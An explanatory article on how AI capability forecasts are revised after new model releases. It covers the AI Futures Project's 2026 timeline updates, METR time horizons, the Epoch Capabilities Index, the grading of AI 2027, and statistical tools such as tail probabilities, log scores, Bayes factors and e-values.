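# Revising AI capability forecasts after a major model release

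## What a capability forecast claims and how it can fail

An AI capability forecast is a probability distribution over what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or over when they will first do a particular task. Research groups, AI companies and online forecasting platforms publish such forecasts, and people who plan for advanced AI use them to judge how much time they have. New models appear every few months, and each release raises the question of whether earlier forecasts still hold.

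On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, replaced its forecasts from 16 August. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said the main reason was a report by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In August the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of that size had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions. Whether the August forecast failed, and in which part, depends on what it claimed.

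### A forecast is a distribution

In the August forecast *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave dates for a milestone they call Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
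| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 50% date is the median, and the periods before the 10% date and after the 90% date are the tails. All three distributions are heavily skewed to the right. Lifland's 10% date, for example, is two and a half years before his median, and his 90% date is four decades after it. Forecasts of this kind usually have this shape because a milestone that hasn't happened yet can't arrive in the past but can take a very long time.

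Kokotajlo's and Halstead's medians differ by fourteen months, but their early tails agree to the month and their late tails differ by almost twenty years. If Automated Coder arrived in the middle of 2031, Kokotajlo would have to explain his forecast, but his two co-authors wouldn't. So "the forecast failed" means little unless we know whose forecast it was and what probability that person had put on the outcome.

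When new evidence arrives before the outcome is known, Bayes' rule determines how much a forecaster should change her probabilities. Suppose she gives 80% to "progress continues at the old rate" and 20% to "progress has sped up", and then a new model gets a very high score. She would have given a score that high a 10% chance at the old rate and a 40% chance at the faster one. Multiplying each hypothesis's initial probability by the chance of the score under it gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, respectively. The products are equal, so each hypothesis now has a probability of 50%.

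One release has moved her from 20% to 50%, and she made no mistake at any point. She had listed the possibility, assigned it a probability, and updated by the amount her earlier probabilities implied. But Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the hypotheses that someone has written down. If the score had been nearly impossible under both of hers, say one in ten thousand and four in ten thousand, the arithmetic would still have given 50%, and she would have done better to conclude that the truth wasn't on her list.

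New evidence should narrow a forecast on average, but a range that widens after a disappointing year isn't necessarily a mistake. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about coding automation, the AI Futures Project answered that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". It added that if progress looks slower than expected, the probability spreads over more years in the right tail, where growth in computing power and the research workforce also slows.

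### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Dates for a milestone like Automated Coder have to rest on something measurable today, and two measures do most of that work. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. METR has skilled people do a collection of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

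$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_m[\log h_m - \log t]\big)$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a person time h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it is shorter. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

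The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, that is, standard test sets. Any one benchmark stops being useful within one to three years, because models reach the top of it. Epoch AI gets round this by stitching old and new benchmarks together with a formula of much the same form:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

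C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model scores 50%, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. A statistical fit estimates all three at once from the observed scores. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the models in Epoch AI's data that solve about half have an ECI near 137. GPT-4, at about 126, solved 1% of those problems and 92% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GPT-5, at 150, solved 87% of the competition problems and 25% of the much harder FrontierMath set. Some of the same models took benchmarks of neighbouring difficulty, which lets the fit place all the benchmarks on one scale.

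The two measures differ mainly in how they determine task difficulty. METR times people doing the tasks, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from which models pass and which fail. A time horizon can therefore be interpreted on its own, but an ECI point is meaningful only relative to other models. The ECI does use far more data, with one edition drawing on 1,123 evaluations of 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

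### Revising by the calendar and revising on an event

A forecaster can revise at fixed intervals (calendar revision) or when some condition is met (event-triggered revision). The AI Futures Project has done both. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, the group tentatively planned to revise every quarter. Other publications delayed the next revision from early summer to mid-August, and the group named it "Q2.5" to acknowledge the delay.

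A measurement report, not a model release, prompted the November revision. The revision says it was published in a hurry because the topic was urgent, and warns that its modelling might contain errors. There is a trade-off between speed and care. The August revision had time for new methods and careful documentation, but it was out of date within three months.

### Five kinds of failure

"Invalidated" is a loose word. People use it for at least five different situations, and these call for different responses.

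| Failure | What happened | What needs a new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary miss | The outcome missed the median but fell within the stated range | Nothing out of turn; the next routine revision takes it in |
| Tail miss | The outcome fell where the forecaster had put almost no probability | The quantity itself, and the model that produced the forecast |
| False assumption | Something on which the forecast rested proved untrue | Everything that rests on it, even if no date has yet gone wrong |
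| Broken question | The measure stopped tracking what the forecaster meant | The question has to change first; then the new question needs its own forecast |
| Unmet condition | The forecast held only if X, and X did not happen | The probability of X, and what happens without X |

It seems best to call a forecast invalidated when its author can no longer use it as it stands. By that definition, a tail miss, a false assumption or a broken question invalidates a forecast. An ordinary miss does not, and a forecast whose condition was never met remains untested.

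Even a good forecast's median will usually be off by some amount, and one outcome in five should fall outside its 10%–90% range. Misses become informative when they fall mostly on one side of the median. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the chance that ten independent outcomes all beat the median is about one in a thousand, even though each result alone would be unremarkable. This calculation depends on the outcomes being independent. One strong release can raise ten benchmark scores in the same week, which is closer to one surprise than ten.

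When an outcome falls in the tail of a forecast, the first step is to check the outcome itself. The group's surprise in November rested on an estimate, and METR had said that a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x would not surprise it. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, most of the surprise goes away. The miss could also be luck, since a group that publishes dozens of distributions will see some outcomes to which it gave only a 4% probability. If the outcome holds up and luck looks implausible, moving the median isn't enough, because that doesn't fix whatever led the model to assign the outcome almost no probability.

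A forecast's assumptions can prove false before any of its predictions come due. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises an earlier estimate that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks was about 4 times as long as on METR's own tasks. The new estimate is around 20 times, with more than 100 times plausible. The expectation that 2026 would be a somewhat slower year than 2025 had rested partly on the lower estimate, and the paper reverses it, although no dated forecast had failed.

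The AI Futures Project had a similar experience at the end of 2025, when its new forecasting model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. Much of the change came from the group's new assumption that AI would speed up AI research less in the period before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, METR reported a figure for almost exactly that speedup, and it was far above what the new model had allowed for. The November surprise was therefore a tail miss and very likely the result of a false assumption as well, which is a warning that corrections to a forecast can also be wrong.

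A broken question is harder to recognise because the numbers can still look normal. Benchmarks break when models reach the maximum score or when the answer key has errors. Questions also break when the measure stops tracking what forecasters want to predict. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues no longer knew which time horizon would correspond to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Even if METR's horizon had followed their expected curve exactly, they could not have inferred from it when coding would be automated. They added two other ways to forecast the same milestone, one based on company revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers' work.

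This category is open to abuse, since a forecaster who was simply wrong would also like to believe that the question was badly chosen. In the same August post, the authors called public awareness of AI their biggest predictive error. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure than the survey they had named, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. A reader reasonably objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, so the survey deserved more trust than the authors' impressions. A decent test is whether the forecaster would have made the same complaint if the result had supported the forecast.

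### AI 2027: a scenario is not a median

It is harder to tell what a forecast claims and how it can fail when it is written as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might progress from mid-2025 onwards at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) follows within the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would come next, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, and they described it as "one of many possible futures" while also stating that their goal was predictive accuracy.

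Those two statements are compatible. A detailed story is improbable even when each step is likely. For example, if each of ten steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, all ten happen about 11% of the time. The story can still be a best guess if no equally detailed story is more probable.

AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely (modal) year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. In a distribution skewed to the right, the mode usually comes before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the remaining 48% to later years, with no later year above 12%. Her modal year is 2027, even though she thinks it 80% likely that the milestone won't arrive that year, and her median falls in 2029.

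Writing a scenario one step at a time can pull the date earlier still. Suppose two stages of development each take an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one year. The most likely length of each stage is zero, so an author who always picks the most likely length for the next stage gets a total of zero. But the most likely total for the two stages together is one year, and the median is about 1.7 years. Real stages of AI development surely don't follow an exponential distribution, but this method still tends to give too early a date whenever stages can run late by more than they can finish early.

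### What the authors corrected in January 2026

When the new model came out at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their prediction. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026), a Romanian retelling of a Guardian story, said the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported a delay of about four years. He attributed it to power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply, whereas the forecasters had stressed their lower estimate of early research speed-ups.

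The AI Futures Project replied to the English-language coverage on 27 January in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), making three complaints. Some articles implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. Some compared the old modal year with a different statistic from the new model. Others presented the default output of the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's parameters.

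The different statistic was the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. It generally differs from the median date, by which the forecast event has a 50% chance of happening. Each of the two exponential stages above has a median of 0.69 years, so setting both to their medians gives 1.39 years, but the median of the total is 1.68 years. Forecasters like the median-parameter run because it produces a single trajectory they can plot.

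Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't changed. In April 2025, Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group takes to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2031. Anyone who compared that with the scenario's modal year of 2027 could have reported a four-year delay on the day the scenario was published, even though Lifland had not revised his forecast.

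The newspapers were still right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035, shifts of roughly two and a half and three and a half years. The group had also contributed to the confusion by naming its product after the mode and not reporting its medians prominently. The clarification didn't spread widely. In April, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still described 2027 as the "prophesied AGI moment".

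The forecasters dropped an assumption and revised the dates that depended on it. The headline that the prediction for 2027 had failed doesn't match any of the five failures, because 2027 hadn't begun.

### Grading reality against the scenario

A scenario has no range around it, so it can't have an ordinary miss or a tail miss. But AI 2027 contained many concrete numbers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, used them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* to estimate how fast the world was moving along its path. They gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means the world is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5x means it is moving half as fast.

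Their aggregate in February 2026 was about 65%, so twelve months of actual progress matched about eight months of progress in the scenario. By August, with more data, the figure was 70–90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method.

Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04x that of a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66x that of the curve they had published, because that curve contained an error.

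The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator. A critic at the blog Second Thoughts noted that AI research uplift, arguably the quantity that drives the whole scenario, was at only 17% of the prediction, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that the revenue of the leading AI companies had since risen above the scenario's figure. Both points are fair. The uplift figure was low partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, so part of the gap came from an error about early 2025 rather than slow progress since then.

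Turning a pace into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{new date} = \text{start} + \frac{\text{scenario date} - \text{start}}{\text{pace}}$$

AI 2027, published in April 2025, places the progress from full coding automation to superintelligence across the whole of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the forecast pace, this becomes 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the authors' own conversion. The same calculation for other paces gives the following dates.

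| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |

The formula also shows why a small early lag deserves attention. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check that autumn, found the world only about one month behind the forecast, with the August predictions essentially fulfilled by the end of September. But a lag of one month in about five is a pace of 80%, and at that pace the events predicted for January 2027 would happen in June. The forecasters' own estimate a few months later was much lower, at 65%, which may only mean that the early predictions were the easiest to meet.

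The method assumes that the future will follow the scenario with every interval stretched by the same factor. This is doubtful when the scenario involves feedback, with AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. If that speed-up depends on reaching a certain level of capability, a delay in reaching it delays later developments by more than a constant factor would suggest. The inputs can also change. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of training compute and of the research workforce to slow, and allowing for this moved the window from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. The method also yields a single date with no tails, so it can't replace a distribution. Kokotajlo seems to have agreed in August, when he let the pace calculation move his date for Automated Coder by one month.

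An average pace can also mislead, because parts of a forecast can progress at different speeds. On the group's reading of METR's November estimate, the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The comparison isn't exact, since METR was estimating the speed of progress at one company and the earlier grading used the authors' own estimates of uplift. Still, this part had looked furthest behind in February, so a reader who relied only on a date calculated from the 65% average pace would have been poorly prepared.

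### Forecasts with a condition

Until August 2026, the group had not settled what its dates assumed about deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary notes implied that the authors had allowed for them, but some had assumed there would be none. In August, Lifland and colleagues decided to make all their future forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI) has the slightly looser condition that there is no *substantial* deliberate slowdown.

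There is a good case for this. What is technically feasible and what governments and companies will permit are separate questions, and someone can know a lot about one and very little about the other. Anybody deciding whether to support a slowdown also needs to know what happens without it. The price is that the forecast no longer answers the question most readers have, which is when the thing will happen. To answer that, they have to supply two more numbers:

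$$P(\text{by 2027}) = P(\text{by 2027} \mid \text{full speed})\,P(\text{full speed}) + P(\text{by 2027} \mid \text{slowdown})\,P(\text{slowdown})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance is 60% at full speed and 20% under a slowdown, and that full speed has a probability of 70%. The total chance is then 0.42 + 0.06 = 48%, but a headline would give only the full-speed figure of 60%.

If a leading AI company voluntarily stopped training its best models for a month, the August condition, read literally, would fail because progress would no longer be as fast as it could be. That reading is too strict to be useful. Some company is always holding something back, so nobody could ever score a forecast that any pause can void. "Substantial" is more sensible, but someone has to define it, preferably before the pause.

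The effect on the date is probably smaller than the length of the pause. Research and data-centre construction can continue while training stops, and developers can make up some of the lost time afterwards. If one company pauses and its competitors keep going, the date when any developer first reaches the milestone can't slip by much more than that company's lead. For example, a developer that is three months ahead and pauses for six months delays the milestone by about three months. An industry-wide pause has no such limit, which is one reason forecasters should treat the two differently.

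A pause can reasonably excuse a forecast when the milestone comes late, but a milestone that comes early still counts as a miss. The forecast was then even further off than it looks, because without the slowdown the milestone would have come earlier still.

If a company pauses development because its newest model alarmed its own staff, the pause is evidence of how capable that model is. Outside forecasters who learn of it should perhaps bring forward the date they would expect under full-speed development and push back the date they actually expect. In a single unconditional forecast, these two changes would partly cancel, and the news would seem to have changed very little.

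The November forecast is conditional on AI companies not slowing down, but Lifland and colleagues want them to slow down if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027. In that case, they concluded, it is incredibly urgent to pause frontier development or slow it substantially. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and also notes that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines. If the companies take the advice, 2027 may well pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the forecast will remain untested. If they ignore it and 2027 still passes without one, the forecast will have missed. Telling these cases apart in 2028 would require a record of who slowed down, when, and by how much.

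## Measuring how surprising a release is

A forecaster has to quantify the surprise to tell an ordinary miss from a tail miss, but few people do. Epoch AI observes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that AI papers routinely open by calling progress fast, while few people say exactly how fast it has been or whether anyone predicted it. The three usual measures of surprise are the tail probability, the logarithmic score and the Bayes factor, and they can give quite different impressions of the same release.

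OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good test case because the company presented it as a breakthrough. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes "a major advance for scientific discovery, mathematics, and health" and "a significant jump in cyber capabilities". Astra scored 167 on the ECI. GPT-5, released 1.07 years earlier on 7 August 2025, scored 150.

How much progress should a forecaster have expected in that time? Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year since then. Extending each rate from GPT-5 gives a forecast for the day of Astra's release:

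$$150 + 15 \times 1.073 = 166.1 \qquad\qquad 150 + 8 \times 1.073 = 158.6$$

A forecast also needs an estimate of its likely error. If we assume for now that scores are normally distributed around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, Astra beat the 15-point forecast by 0.45 standard deviations and the 8-point forecast by 4.2.

### The tail probability

The tail probability is the probability that a forecast gave to a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a score x that came in high, under a forecast F, it is

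$$p = P_F(X \ge x)$$

Under the 15-point forecast, a score of 167 or more had a probability of 33%. If that forecast is right, about one release in three should do at least this well, so Astra was no surprise at all. Under the 8-point forecast the probability was about 1 in 77,000. (For a milestone that arrives early, the equivalent is the probability the forecaster gave to its arriving by that date.)

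This calculation counts only high scores as surprising. A forecaster who would have been equally surprised by a low score should double the figure. Before seeing the result, forecasters should decide whether to count low scores too.

The tail probability is easy to understand, but it makes vague forecasts look better than they are. If a forecaster had expected 166.1 with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 2, her tail probability for Astra would be 46%, and she would look even less surprised than the first forecaster. But with a forecast that wide, she would have looked unsurprised by almost any score.

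### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score fixes this by rewarding a forecaster for concentrating probability where the result falls. It is the logarithm of the probability density f that she had placed on the actual result:

$$S = \ln f(x)$$

For a yes-or-no question, the score uses the probability assigned to the actual outcome instead of the density. Higher scores are better. With a standard deviation of 2, the 15-point forecast scores −1.71 and the 8-point forecast −10.46. The vague forecast, with a standard deviation of 10, scores −3.23. It was centred in the right place, but it scores 1.5 lower than the 15-point forecast because it spread its probability over more outcomes that didn't happen.

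A forecaster maximises her expected logarithmic score by stating what she believes, which is why contests use scores of this kind. A score is informative only when compared with the scores of other forecasts of the same quantity. Measuring the ECI in tenths of a point, for example, would change all the densities and shift all three scores by the same amount, leaving the differences between them unchanged.

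### The Bayes factor

The Bayes factor expresses such a gap as a ratio. It compares the density that one forecast placed on the result with the density that a stated rival placed on it:

$$B = \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = e^{S_1 - S_0}$$

For Astra, the two logarithmic scores differ by 8.75, which gives a Bayes factor of about 6,000 to 1 in favour of the 15-point trend. A forecaster multiplies her earlier odds by this factor to get her new odds. This is the Bayes' rule calculation from before in a more compact form.

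The tail probability doesn't compare the forecast with an alternative, so a low one can't show by itself that the forecasting model is wrong. Suppose Astra had scored 171. The 15-point forecast would have given a score that high a probability of only 0.7%, and many people would have rejected the forecast. But the 8-point forecast would have missed by 6.2 standard deviations, and the Bayes factor would have favoured the 15-point forecast by about ten million to one. If those were the only two hypotheses, the forecaster should have become more confident in the 15-point forecast.

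She should also have gone looking for a third hypothesis, and that is the proper use of a low tail probability. It is a reason to search for a rival, and the Bayes factor then determines whether the rival does any better. There is even a limit on how much better it can do. If the forecast missed by z standard deviations, then a rival with the same normal error can beat it by at most

$$B_{\max} = e^{z^2/2}$$

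which happens when the rival predicted the exact result. A tail probability of 4%, roughly the size of the AI Futures Project's surprise in November, corresponds to a z of 1.75 and a limit of about 4.6 to 1. That is worth something, but a forecaster who started at 10 to 1 in favour of her model should still believe it more than the rival. A rival with a narrower error could exceed the limit, but anyone who claims to have expected exactly the observed score, give or take a tenth of a point, had better have written it down beforehand.

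For Astra's 0.45 standard deviations, the limit is 1.1 to 1, so Astra provides essentially no evidence that progress has sped up from 15 points a year to any faster rate. Its result is about 11 times as likely under a trend of 15 points a year as under one of 20.

The result also depends on the starting point. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 162.5 in June, which accounts for most of the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra. Starting from Fable 5, the two rates predict 166.0 and 164.4 for 3 September, and Astra's score is only about twice as likely under the faster rate. The factor of 6,000 applies to whether progress since GPT-5 kept to the faster rate. For someone who had already seen Fable 5, the factor for updating on Astra alone is much closer to 2.

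Another reason real Bayes factors are often modest is that forecasters have to estimate the rival hypothesis from the same data. When Epoch AI compared a two-slope trend with a single straight line, on 17 record-setting models, the factor in favour of two slopes was only 5.7. The method penalises a hypothesis for each extra number that has to be fitted to the data. This penalty doesn't apply to the 8-point and 15-point forecasts because both were fixed before Astra appeared.

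### How much error to assume

These figures all depend on the assumed error of 2 points and on the normal distribution, in which very large misses almost never happen. A Student t distribution has a similar shape but fatter tails, which get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom decreases. With 3 degrees of freedom, a result at least 4.2 error units above the forecast has a probability of about 1 in 80, compared with 1 in 77,000 for the normal. Switching to the t distribution also changes the Bayes factor for the 15-point trend over the 8-point trend.

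| Assumed error | Normal distribution | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | over 10¹⁵ to 1 | 370 to 1 |
| 2 points | 6,000 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 3 points | 50 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 4 points | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

These differences can change which rate a forecaster favours. Suppose a sceptic thought, at GPT-5's release, that a return to the old rate was 100 times as likely as a continuation of the new one. After Astra, she should have favoured the new rate by about 60 to 1 if she assumed normal errors of 2 points. With the Student t, she should still have favoured the old rate by more than 2 to 1. She and her critics could therefore agree on every score and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about how likely large flukes are.

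A standard deviation of 2 points may be too small. Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026 gives 90% confidence intervals about 6 points wide for the strongest models of that summer. That width corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.0 points, but it reflects only measurement uncertainty. Models also differ in how far they truly are above or below the trend.

The same analysis contains a forecast that includes both. Epoch AI refitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the data and added the scatter of individual models around the line, using a Student t distribution. For a record-setting model released on 3 September, this gave a central estimate of 165.3 and a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. A normal distribution with a 90% range that wide would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, which gives a Bayes factor of around 130 to 1. So a standard deviation of 2 points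 is probably somewhat too low, which makes the Bayes factor of 6,000 to 1 somewhat too high.

That range is also the best evidence that Astra was on trend, since Epoch AI had collected the data two days before the release. Astra was 1.7 points above the centre and well inside the range. It fits the 15-point trend under every error in the table, but the evidence it provides against the old rate varies from overwhelming to fairly weak, depending on the error used.

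OpenAI's description could still be accurate. A model can make a large jump in cyber capabilities while an average over many benchmarks rises at its usual rate, and even the usual 15 points a year is a lot of progress. But revising a general capability forecast because the announcement sounded dramatic would have been a mistake.

### Many metrics, one release

The ECI was one of many numbers available for Astra, and people could use different ones to call the release a shock or a disappointment. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about half as long per task as its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index but only matched Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also got two very different scores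 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on the same day.

Suppose a forecaster follows ten independent metrics, her forecasts for all of them are right, and she reacts whenever a result lands in a 4% tail. The chance that at least one of the ten sets her off is

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{10} \approx 34\%$$

So roughly one release in three will produce a "4% surprise" on at least one metric, even though her forecasts are well calibrated. To keep the overall rate at 4%, she would have to set the threshold for each metric at a tail probability of about 0.4%.

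Real benchmarks aren't independent. If all ten were perfectly correlated, the chance would still be 4%, so the true figure for a typical set is probably between 4% and the figure for independent benchmarks. A 0.4% threshold is therefore too strict, and she will miss some real changes. A harder problem is that readers of a launch announcement usually don't know how many metrics the company looked at before choosing which to put at the top. The simplest protection is to name the metric before the release and treat a surprise on any other metric as a suggestion for what to watch next time.

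### Tests that survive repeated looks

New models arrive every few weeks, so forecasters also check the same metric repeatedly, which causes a similar problem. If a forecaster checks her accumulated data ten times at equal intervals and raises the alarm whenever an ordinary significance test passes the 5% threshold, she will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. If she never stops checking, she is certain to raise one eventually.

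Statisticians have a neat solution called an e-value. This is a quantity that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the forecast is true. A Bayes factor for a fixed rival g against the forecast f has this property, because averaging it under the forecast gives

$$\int f(x)\,\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx = \int g(x)\,dx = 1$$

It helps to think of it as a bet. Someone starts with one dollar and bets on the rival at odds that the forecaster considers fair. After each release she puts everything she has on the next one, so her money is the product of all the Bayes factors so far. This product is a sequential likelihood ratio. If the forecast is right she can't expect to make money, however she times her bets, and the chance that her dollar *ever* grows to 25 dollars is at most 1 in 25. In general,

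$$P\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g_i(x_i)}{f_i(x_i)} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

Before the next release, you write down the forecast, its error, a rival forecast and the false-alarm rate α you will accept. You start at 1, multiply by the new Bayes factor at each release, and make a new forecast if the product reaches 1/α, which is 25 for a rate of 4%. You can check the product as often as you like and stop whenever you like. You can also change the rival between releases, as long as you do so before you see the score it has to predict.

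Suppose someone believed at the release of GPT-5 that progress would return to 8 points a year, and we test her forecast against the rival forecast of 15 points a year. The scores before Astra come from Epoch AI's September data, and the error is again normal with a standard deviation of 2.

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Bayes factor for 15 over 8 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
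| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 7.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 82 | 980 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 65 | 64,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 6,000 | 400 million |

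The product passes 25 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April, more than four months before Astra. For the first few months the evidence slightly favored the wrong rate, because two rates that start from the same place take time to diverge. Replacing the normal distribution with the Student t lowers the April product from 980 to about 130, but the alarm still comes with the same release. The choice of error distribution therefore matters less for the timing of the alarm than it did for the verdict on a single model.

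This example has two problems. Epoch AI estimated the 15-point rate from data that included the first two models in the table, so the rival rate wasn't strictly fixed in advance, though the alarm still comes in April if those rows are dropped. Record-setting models are also more likely than others to have had lucky measurements, which biases the test against the slower rate.

The most serious problem is that the calculation treats every miss as independent of the ones before it. If a model inherits its predecessor's lead over the trend, the forecast for each release should start from the last record, as in the calculation that started from Fable 5. With the same 2-point error at each step, the running product in September would be only about 3, and the alarm would never have gone off. In Epoch AI's data, all thirteen record-setting reasoning models stayed within about 2.3 points of one straight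 line for 21 months. This suggests that misses don't build up much, although a line fitted to thirteen points will always look fairly good.

E-values also help when a forecaster follows many metrics. The average of several e-values is an e-value, even if the metrics rise and fall together, so a forecaster who follows ten benchmarks can average the ten running products and keep the threshold of 25. Averaging also lets her test for changes in either direction. Someone testing the 15-point forecast on Astra could have bet half her dollar on 10 points a year and half on 20, and she would have lost about 95% of it.

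### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

These tools are easiest to understand through a case in which forecasters were badly surprised. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of high-school math competition problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. The other two tested computer vision. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters had to give probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central guesses.

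| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Four independent, well-calibrated forecasts would produce two or more misses about 5% of the time, so the number of misses alone wouldn't discredit the forecasts. The size of the misses was a bigger problem. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and the best model got 50%.

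Some of that distance came from Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution participants could enter on some questions, so the stated tails were thinner than the forecasters' real ones. This can't explain the whole miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a participant who was later one of the AI 2027 forecasters, thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have entered any distribution he wanted.

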